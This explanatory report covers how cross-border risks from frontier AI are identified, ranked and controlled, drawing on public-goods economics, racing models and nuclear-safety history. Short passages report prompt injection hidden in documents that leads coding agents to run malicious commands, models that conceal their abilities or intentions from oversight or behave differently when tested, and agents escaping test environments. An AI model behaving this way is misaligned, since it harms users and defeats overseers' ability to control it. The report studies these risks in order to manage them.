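# Managing the global risks of AI: how dangers are identified, ranked and controlled across borders

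## Risk management and the dangers from AI that cross borders

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, deciding whether that is acceptable, and acting if it is not. Nuclear operators, airlines and drug makers have practised it for decades under national regulators, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have started to borrow their methods. But an AI system can harm people in countries that neither built it nor agreed to its use, a problem that most older industries face only in their worst accidents.

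Two groups of scientists assessed these dangers for governments in 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published its preliminary report in July. Both groups describe what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may settle on measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may get it only after the harm has occurred.

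### Hazard, risk and the risk-management cycle

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is something that could cause harm, however unlikely, while risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *Hazard and Risk*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, uses the example of water spilled on a floor. The water is still a hazard after someone puts a barrier across the doorway, but the barrier almost eliminates the risk because nobody walks through. An AI model that can write a working attack on a power grid's software is likewise a hazard. The risk depends on who can access the model, what safeguards are in place, and whether the grid's operators have already fixed the flaw that the attack exploits.

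Many workplace definitions of risk mention only likelihood, which is enough for minor hazards such as wet floors. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the definition in an international safety standard, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Including severity matters for AI because a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is a far greater risk than the same chance of a sprained ankle.

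A passenger lift can illustrate the whole cycle, using invented figures. An engineer first identifies what could go wrong, such as the rope snapping or the doors opening onto an empty shaft. She estimates that the rope will snap once in 1,000 years of service and that the fall would kill whoever was inside. She compares this with the owner's risk tolerance, the level of risk the owner has declared acceptable, which here is one fatal fall in a million years of service. The risk is a thousand times too high, so she reduces it by fitting a brake that grips the guide rails whenever the car drops too fast. If the brake fails on one occasion in 1,000, the yearly chance of a fatal fall, which now requires both failures, is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which just meets the tolerance.

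Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the failures are independent, and they would not be if a damp shaft rusted both the rope and the brake. So the engineer keeps monitoring. If later tests show that the brake fails one time in 100, the chance of a fatal fall is one in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the limit, and the engineer starts the cycle again.

Ziosi and colleagues set out much the same stages for AI, but begin with a planning stage in which an organisation sets its criteria. This order is sensible because people who choose a tolerance after seeing the risk estimate can choose one that the estimate already meets. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also starts from a stated tolerance, then uses it to derive warning signs and the safeguards that each should trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a proper tolerance as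 the maximum risk that a company will accept, expressed as probability and severity.

Bengio and colleagues found that, in practice, AI companies often leave their risk tolerance implicit in their policies. Some describe it in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under a marginal limit, total risk can build up gradually, because small additions that were each acceptable at the time may add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted all at once.

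A lift is also an easier case for this method than AI. Its engineer has a long record of rope failures to count and a machine that does one thing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards date from a time when AI systems also did one thing each. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a given harmful behaviour will not occur in present systems. The lift's owner, riders and inspector also all live under one country's law, whereas the company that sets the tolerance for an AI system and the people who bear the risk may be on different continents.

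### What frontier AI can do, and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the label passes to new systems every few months. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and analysing a dataset. Each system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights by training the model on very large amounts of data. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. A person can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may act on a bad decision before anyone reviews it.

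METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR rates a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it, and a model's score is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. At the start of 2026, the best score on software tasks was about five hours. A model released two and a half months after the record holder scored about twelve hours, although METR had so few long tasks that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. By November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate lasted, the length would increase tenfold in a year.

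The November figures come from METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer, and in the same update they did badly on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

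That limit is less reassuring for security, because an attacker can check whether a break-in worked and, after failing, try again, even if half the attempts fail. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that when Mozilla used advanced models on its Firefox browser, the number of security bugs it fixed rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Another model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. Defenders found these flaws and could repair them, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited them.

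A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest systems. The panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Private firms produced 91% of the total. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so frontier models probably come from even fewer countries than these counts suggest. Computing power is more concentrated. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%.

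This concentration affects who can carry out the risk-management cycle. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and many developing countries, as Dickinson writes in *AI explained*, depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect or audit. A government in that position can do little to identify or estimate risks itself and has to rely on others' assessments.

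### Three ways harm leaves its country of origin

Harm from AI can reach other countries when someone abroad uses or copies a model, when an AI agent acts on foreign computers, or when the damage itself spreads.

Use is the simplest of these. Many people use frontier models through an online service that the developer runs. A fraudster in one country can use a model from a second country to defraud victims in a third, but the developer can at least watch for this and close the account. This protection is uneven, though. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits, such as the use of mobile-money services, which a scam in East Africa might exploit.

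Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. This can appeal to a country that builds no frontier models, because it can keep sensitive data at home and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. But Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that people can run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Harm can also spread without malicious intent, because when hospitals and banks in many countries build on one model, a single fault in it can reach all of them.

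An AI agent can cross a border even if nobody on the other side chose to use it. It can run on a server in one country and log in to, or break into, a computer in another. Sometimes a person has told it to do so, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. An outsider may also take over someone else's agent. In tests that the UN panel cites, attackers hid instructions in the documents and code that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

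An agent may also overstep its instructions with no attacker involved. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but that judgement has dated quickly. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour. The UN panel, writing seven months later, did not conclude that anyone had lost control of a system in this sense, but it warned that the risk grows significantly as agents gain autonomy, and that existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions.

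Damage can also spread across borders after the AI system has played its part. If someone made a pathogen with a model's help and released it in their own city, airline passengers would soon carry the disease abroad, even though no model or agent had crossed a border. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop such a person. Financial shocks spread in a similar way, since when a bank fails in one country, its lenders in others lose money.

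A country acting alone has different defences in each case. It can repair its own computers and block a foreign online service, though it can hardly block a copy that its residents have already downloaded. Even a complete ban on AI at home would not protect it from an epidemic that began elsewhere. It can prepare for the damage or try to get the country of origin to prevent such an epidemic.

### Security, welfare and public goods

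Global security here covers war, the sabotage of essential systems such as power grids and hospitals, and epidemics, whether deliberate or accidental. Welfare covers people's living conditions, including their livelihoods, health and political freedom. The two overlap because a pandemic, for example, can also put people out of work.

Harms to welfare can cross borders less visibly than an attack does. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of a few firms in a few countries, governments elsewhere that rely on taxing wages may lose revenue without being able to tax the profits. The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. On political freedom, the panel is concerned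 that AI makes it easier to monitor whole populations and that control of the technology by a few firms and states could help authoritarian rule.

The kind of evidence researchers have varies greatly from one danger to another. They can already count some harms. The panel gives an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. For the largest possible harms, such as loss of control, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and experts disagree about how severe these harms could become.

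Preventing an epidemic at its source protects everyone, including people who did not pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define it by two properties: nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The eradication of smallpox has both. A child born in Peru today is safe from the disease whether or not Peru helped pay for the vaccination campaign, and her safety does not reduce that of a child in Kenya. Ocean fish lack the second property because a catch leaves fewer for other boats, and satellite networks lack the first because the operator can lock out anyone who does not pay.

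Keeping an AI system from starting an epidemic or escaping human control is a global public good, because it has both properties of a public good on a worldwide scale. This gives every government and company a reason to free ride, that is, to enjoy the protection and let others pay for it. Some AI safety measures are not global public goods. A hospital that secures its own network, for example, mostly protects itself and its patients.

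## Economic theory: why AI safety is undersupplied

A good can have one of a public good's two properties without the other, so economists sort goods into four types. Blomquist and colleagues give an international example of each type, and the table pairs each with an example from AI.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier can exclude people | Private good: an oil reserve; computing time on an AI company's chips | Club good: a satellite network; a frontier model behind a paid service |
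| Nobody can exclude people | Common good: ocean fish; the hours of volunteers who accept bug reports from anyone with an AI model | Public good: a stable climate; safety from an epidemic that someone started with AI |

Markets can supply private and club goods because sellers can turn away anyone who does not pay, which the supplier of a public good cannot do. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the company and the rest on strangers. The company saves money by leaving the safeguard out, but the world loses a net $90 million. A government that counts only the harm to its own citizens can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

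Companies' behaviour shows some sign of this. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) drew on discussions with more than 200 experts. Small and medium-sized firms commonly said that hostile uses of their products were rarely a top priority, and that they felt far less equipped to deal with the problem than the large AI companies. The paper concludes that self-governance will not be enough and that governments have to set common minimum standards. However, the discussions cannot show whether firms neglect a danger because the harm would fall on others or because they have nobody on staff who understands it.

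### What the public good is

People who call AI safety a global public good do not all mean the same thing. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In a statement that Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wrote that the global nature of the risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They called for an international body to ensure that states register advanced models and set tripwires, which are warning levels that trigger action. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross agreed red lines. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety research, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development.

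Blomquist and colleagues compare this with other statements from the same year. The Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio and other AI experts put forward that September, treats scientific understanding of AI as the good. A working report by Wang, Jia and colleagues instead treats the capacity to govern AI as the good, which countries can build by copying policies that worked elsewhere. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI counted several goods: technical safety, scientific knowledge, institutions and the infrastructure that countries need to develop AI at all.

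These answers lead to different policies. If knowledge is the good, then publishing research supplies much of it. But a country with access to all the research on safe design can still suffer when a foreign company ignores it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore separate the core good, everyone's freedom from certain dangers, from the tools that help to provide it. Many of these tools are private or club goods, because a company can keep a testing tool secret and specialists who work for one laboratory are not available to another. But nobody can restrict the resulting protection to paying customers.

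Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, applies the term to advanced AI itself. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he argues that AI capable of transforming society creates three new classes of catastrophe: weak actors could cause destructive chaos, strong actors could concentrate power, and people could lose control to rogue AI systems.

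In other writings, Bengio says that large-scale malicious use covers the manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that even if researchers solved the technical problem of controlling AI, the world would still lack political institutions to stop one person, company or government from abusing a system that obeyed it perfectly. The technical problem also remains unsolved for machines smarter than people. Malicious use, abuse of power and loss of control are all global dangers, and Bengio states in lecture slides that neither market forces nor competition between nations alone can manage AI that poses them. Bengio concludes that societies will flourish alongside AI only if they recognise its risks as global and manage it as a global public good.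 An earlier essay, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, presents such a network as a "plan B" in case regulation fails.

The label does not fit today's AI. A frontier model behind a paid service is a club good, and governments have restricted exports of AI technology to keep it that way. A developer could make the model a public good, in the economist's sense, by publishing its weights, but that would give weak actors access too. Leaving it with a few owners limits the chaos but concentrates power further. Bengio's proposal therefore makes most sense as a claim about who should decide how AI develops and who should benefit, rather than a call to give it to everyone. The economics of public goods applies more directly to what Blomquist and colleagues call the core good, the protection that everyone enjoys when AI does not cause a catastrophe.

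### Three ways in which contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, and the amount of a best-shot good equals the largest. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security, illustrates the three rules with a walled city, whose safety may depend on the total work of all the builders, on the lowest point of a single wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

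Five countries can show why the rule matters. Each can make one safety effort, which costs it 3 (billion dollars, say).

Under the summation rule, suppose each of five countries can pay 3 for an effort that gives every country 1. If all five act, each receives 5 and comes out 2 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other four act receives 4 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, acting returns only 1 to the country that pays 3, so nobody acts and all five end up with 0.

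*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives the general condition. Let *n* players choose how much to contribute, and let each unit that anyone contributes give every player λ. A player's payoff is then

λ × (everyone's contributions) − (own contribution).

If λ is below 1, a player gets back less than it puts in and does best by contributing nothing. If λ is above 1/*n*, the group as a whole gets back more than it puts in. The trap exists when λ is between these two values. In the example, an outlay of 3 returns 1 to each of the five countries, so λ is 1/3, which is between 1/5 and 1. The range widens as the number of players grows. With two countries, the trap exists only if each gets back more than half of an outlay, while with 190 countries more than a 190th is enough.

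When some players have more at stake than others, the outcome can be better but uneven. *SoK* summarises the economist Hal Varian's finding that everyone else free rides on the player whose benefit is highest relative to its cost. Binding promises could improve on this. In the setting of *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, the best promise ties a player's contribution to the average of the others' contributions, so a free rider lowers what everyone else gives. Software can enforce such a promise between traders, but no court or program can reliably enforce one between governments.

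The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free ride when every other country is expected to act. Suppose each country receives 5 if all five act, and nothing otherwise. When all act, each gains 2 after subtracting the 3 it spends on acting, and a country that dropped out would lose that gain for itself and everyone else. But if a country expects even one of the others to stay out, it would lose 3 by acting and get nothing in return. "All act" and "none acts" are therefore both stable.

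Whether a country acts then depends on how much it trusts the others to act. Acting is worthwhile if there is more than a 60% chance that all four others will act, since 60% of 5 is 3. If the country judges each of the others separately, it has to be about 88% sure of each one, because 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 is about 0.6. With 20 countries and the same costs and benefits, it would have to be about 97% sure of each. Inspections can help here in a way that they would not under the summation rule, where a country does best by staying out even if it is certain that everyone else is acting.

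Trust is harder to establish when contributors know only their own costs. Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link good under this condition in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. Several stable outcomes are possible even if the contributors start out alike, and the best of them is still inefficient. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) reports more hopeful results for "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help. It finds arrangements that countries would keep to without an outside enforcer, and that make some better off and none worse off. However, the analysis begins with identical countries, and the countries that build frontier AI are very different from those that do not.

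For a best-shot good, one effort is enough and a second adds nothing. If the effort costs 3, and one country gains 4 from it while the others gain 1 each, that country will pay, come out 1 ahead and protect everyone. Having two such countries can be worse than having one, because each comes out 1 ahead if it pays but 4 ahead if the other does, so both may wait.

AI safety contains goods of all three types. Blomquist and colleagues put shared standards for safety assessment under the summation rule, because many countries and companies have to work on and adopt them. Incident reports and funding for safety research also belong there, since each adds a little to what everyone knows.

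Basic safety measures and monitoring are closer to a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere. The Canadian broadcaster Global News made this point about rogue AI in a 2023 article about Bengio's ideas, writing that "all it takes is one country, one company or even one person". There are fewer links than that today, because a country without large computing clusters cannot easily train a frontier model. The weakest link is probably the most careless of a few dozen developers. The number of links rises when someone publishes or steals a model's weights, because it then includes everyone who has a copy and the computers to run it.

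Scientific breakthroughs are best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one team has a method that works for frontier AI, others can copy it. But the method protects nobody from a company that does not use it, so its adoption is a weakest-link good. A rich country might pay for the discovery in its own interest, but the harder problem of getting every company to adopt it would remain.

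### Racing and cutting corners

A developer in a race may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken, because they slow it down. This goes further than free riding, which is only a failure to help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such races.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins,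 and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, because a rival's AI would have been just as likely to succeed, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss are equal, at

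*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that expression is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because skill then matters more to the outcome and corner-cutting less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

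| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to reduce its own safety and overtake. Adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that had no need to take risks.

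Nobody has measured µ or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single finish line, whereas real companies release a new AI model every few months, and a company whose product fails publicly may lose customers. The most important assumption is that precautions slow developers down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also assumes this without showing it, and takes racing to mean that a developer prioritizes being first over reducing risk.

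The model's result about knowledge covers only knowledge of capability, so it does not necessarily count against the disclosure that the Venice scientists wanted. A developer that proved to its rivals that it was taking precautions would give them a different kind of information, which they would need for any agreement to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with building trust and merging teams.

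Not every race is a trap. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two players who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage *r* to both. If the damage adds up when both start, there are three possibilities:

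- With *r* at 1/4, both start and both are glad of it, since each ends up with 1/2.
- With *r* at 3/4, each player still gains by starting, because 1 is more than 3/4, but both end up with −1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. It arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1.
- With *r* at 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither starts.

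Conitzer then supposes that self-improving AI either destroys everything or is harmless, whoever starts it, so a second player starting it adds no further risk. With *r* at 3/2, the game now has two stable outcomes, as with a weakest-link good. Neither player wants to start if the other doesn't, but once one has started, the other might as well collect the benefit, since the risk is there anyway. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, each lighting candles because the other is. The common argument that a rival will build dangerous AI regardless, so we may as well build it too, depends on this assumption. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions, and doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to put a number on *r*.

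Neither model includes anyone outside the race. In Conitzer's first case, *r* is 1/4 and the damage adds up. If that case also included three countries that build nothing, the two builders would gain 1/2 each, but the other three would each suffer damage of 1/2, so the five together would be worse off by 1/2. The builders would have no reason to negotiate a halt, because both gain from the race. An agreement between the leading AI powers would therefore protect everyone else only as far as those powers felt endangered.

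### Sharing safety work with a rival

Treating safety as a public good suggests that countries should pool their work on it, but some of that work also makes AI more capable. Better tools for seeing how a model reaches its answers help people supervise it, and they can also help developers build more powerful applications. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has improved both safety and performance. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents an advance in capability as one in safety.

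Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reply in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger depends on the kind of work. They look for four risks: that cooperation advances AI capabilities everywhere, that it helps the rival more than oneself, that it reveals secrets, and that it gives the rival a chance to commit sabotage. There is a precedent for cooperation that avoids these risks. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonations, which was simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

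Methods for verifying claims about AI do fairly well on all four counts. If two countries develop a way to confirm how much computing power a training run used, neither learns how to build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre might see more than they should, and a rival might hide a flaw in the method so it could fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying people who find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they mostly contain what all sides already know. However, states have sometimes shaped international standards to their own advantage.

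Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations to be more difficult, though they do not rule it out. A rival could use shared computers to build something harmful, and testing whether a model can help make weapons may reveal what the testers know about weapons.

Scientists from rival countries have since drawn up research priorities together. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, worked on the 2026 list. It came out of a meeting Singapore organised that May, the second in a series that began in April 2025. The priorities include screening orders for synthetic DNA, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and reporting serious incidents in a shared format. The contributors say that research on managing AI's risks is often in every side's interest, at least where it does not touch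 sensitive intellectual property. They also want better evaluations, including tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. Cooperating on evaluations need not conflict with Bucknall and colleagues' caution, since two countries can share a testing method and keep the most sensitive questions to themselves.

These conclusions rest on expert judgement about which work is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure the benefits of sharing, and an area might carry little risk because little depends on it. Much probably does depend on verification, because countries need a lot of confidence in one another before they will contribute to a weakest-link good.

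Because safety and capability overlap, some safety research also improves products, which gives companies their own reason to fund it. The shortage should be worst for safety work that doesn't help sell products. Blomquist and colleagues' list of measures that are clearly separate from capability includes much of this work, such as procedures for responding to incidents and tools that let outsiders audit a model. Companies therefore have little reason to do much of the work that rivals can most safely share, which strengthens the case for public funding.

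### Everyone's job and the few who create the risk

Calling the safety of frontier AI a responsibility of all humanity may give the few companies and states that build it an excuse. Blomquist and colleagues say it is reasonable to argue that leading developers and states should act first, and warn that talk of global public goods could weaken that argument. They add that a company may invest less in safety research if everyone expects it to give the results away. Poorer countries also have reasons to object to an equal share of the burden.

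One reply comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed in 1965 that some groups, which he called "privileged", contain a member with enough at stake to provide a public good alone. The country that gained 4 from an effort costing 3 made its group privileged. On this view, the leading AI powers are the obvious candidates to provide AI safety, because they have the means to make frontier AI safer and a great deal to lose if it goes wrong. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries in the process.

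But a country that pays for everyone's safety still buys only as much as it wants for itself. Suppose a second effort would also cost 3 and bring that country 2 and each of the other four 1. The total benefit would be 6, twice the cost, but the country would refuse because its own benefit would be less than the cost. Rivalry can reduce its contribution further, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may set off more racing.

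The other response is liability, which makes developers count the losses of people they harm as their own costs by requiring them to compensate those people. In the earlier example, the company that faced $5 million of harm would now face all $100 million, so the $10 million safeguard would be worth buying. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, Bengio made a related recommendation that developers be required to have independent auditors or insurers assess their products, because regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. Insurers that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to look for dangers in advance.

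Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only if some insurer could cover losses on that scale. Victims abroad also need a court that will hear their case and that the company has to obey.

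## Case histories: how nuclear power, aviation and medicine limit risk

In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a company has to convince a public authority that its product is safe enough before operating or selling it, and the authority keeps checking afterwards. Governments have used these rules as well as liability to prevent reactor meltdowns, air crashes and poisonous drugs. As Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, governments often introduced them surprisingly late, after an accident had harmed members of the public.

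### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Early nuclear engineers relied on several layers of protection, an approach they called defence in depth. If the metal tubes around the fuel failed, a steel vessel would hold the radioactive material, and if the vessel failed, a containment building would. Many people tried and failed to calculate the chance that every layer would fail, and Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the results as wildly inconsistent. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the chance of the worst accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s one contractor could only say that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. A second method gave figures between one in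 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff thought the estimates useless.

Bell Labs devised a better method, the fault tree, in 1962 for the American missile programme. An analyst starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first mishap and traces what follows if each safeguard works or fails. Together the two methods form the core of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it.

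Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years. The event tree then branches. Emergency cooling works or fails, and if it fails and the core melts, the containment building holds or leaks. The fault tree supplies the chance that emergency cooling fails, which happens if both of its pumps fail or if they lose their power supply. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the power one time in 1,000, that chance is about

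1/100 × 1/100 + 1/1,000 = 0.0011.

A broken pipe therefore causes a meltdown about once in 90,000 reactor-years. If the containment leaks in one out of ten of these meltdowns, a large release of radioactivity happens about once in 900,000 reactor-years.

The fault trees are useful even if these numbers are rough. A third pump would make a failure of emergency cooling only about 9% less likely, while a second, independent power supply would make it about 90% less likely. The power supply would still be the better purchase if all of these faults were three times as common.

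Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led nearly 60 experts in the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked its very low accident probabilities so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the margin of error. Its analysts had too little data and dealt badly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. They also gave operators no credit for improvising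 during an accident, which made the estimated risk higher. Lewis and colleagues added that nobody can list every path to an accident, so any such calculation remains open to doubt. One of the group's seven members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already proved.

Early in 1979 the NRC disavowed the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of cooling water and mistakes by its operators. The study had listed both among the main dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Wellock argues in *The Reactor Safety Study*, his short history for the NRC, that the accident rescued the method. Officials had wanted it to prove that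 reactors were safe, but after 1979 engineers could use it to look for dangers.

An AI company could draw the same trees for the theft of a model's weights or for an agent's escape from a test environment. It would need people who understand everything around the model, including who can copy the weights and who reads the monitoring alerts at night. It could start without reliable probabilities. Lewis and colleagues recommended the method even where data were lacking, to map the paths to an accident, provided analysts stated the limits of their knowledge.

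### One core damage in 10,000 reactor-years

Once regulators could estimate the chance of a meltdown, they had to decide what chance was acceptable. In 1986 the NRC set two goals. Under the first, the risk that a reactor accident will kill someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. The second applies the same percentage to fatal cancers. In practice, analysts treat the accident goal as a yearly chance of death of no more than one in two million.

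The 1986 policy contained no number for core damage, but in 1987 an advisory committee proposed the better-known figure of one instance of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a subsidiary objective (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997). Behrens and Özcan describe this figure as something operators have to demonstrate. However, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, an international survey (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), lists it as an objective rather than a limit, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stated that its safety goals are not for deciding individual licences.

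Other countries made different choices. Gordon and colleagues found that one in 100,000 is a common benchmark, especially for new plants, while the Dutch regulator sets a limit of one in a million. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number.

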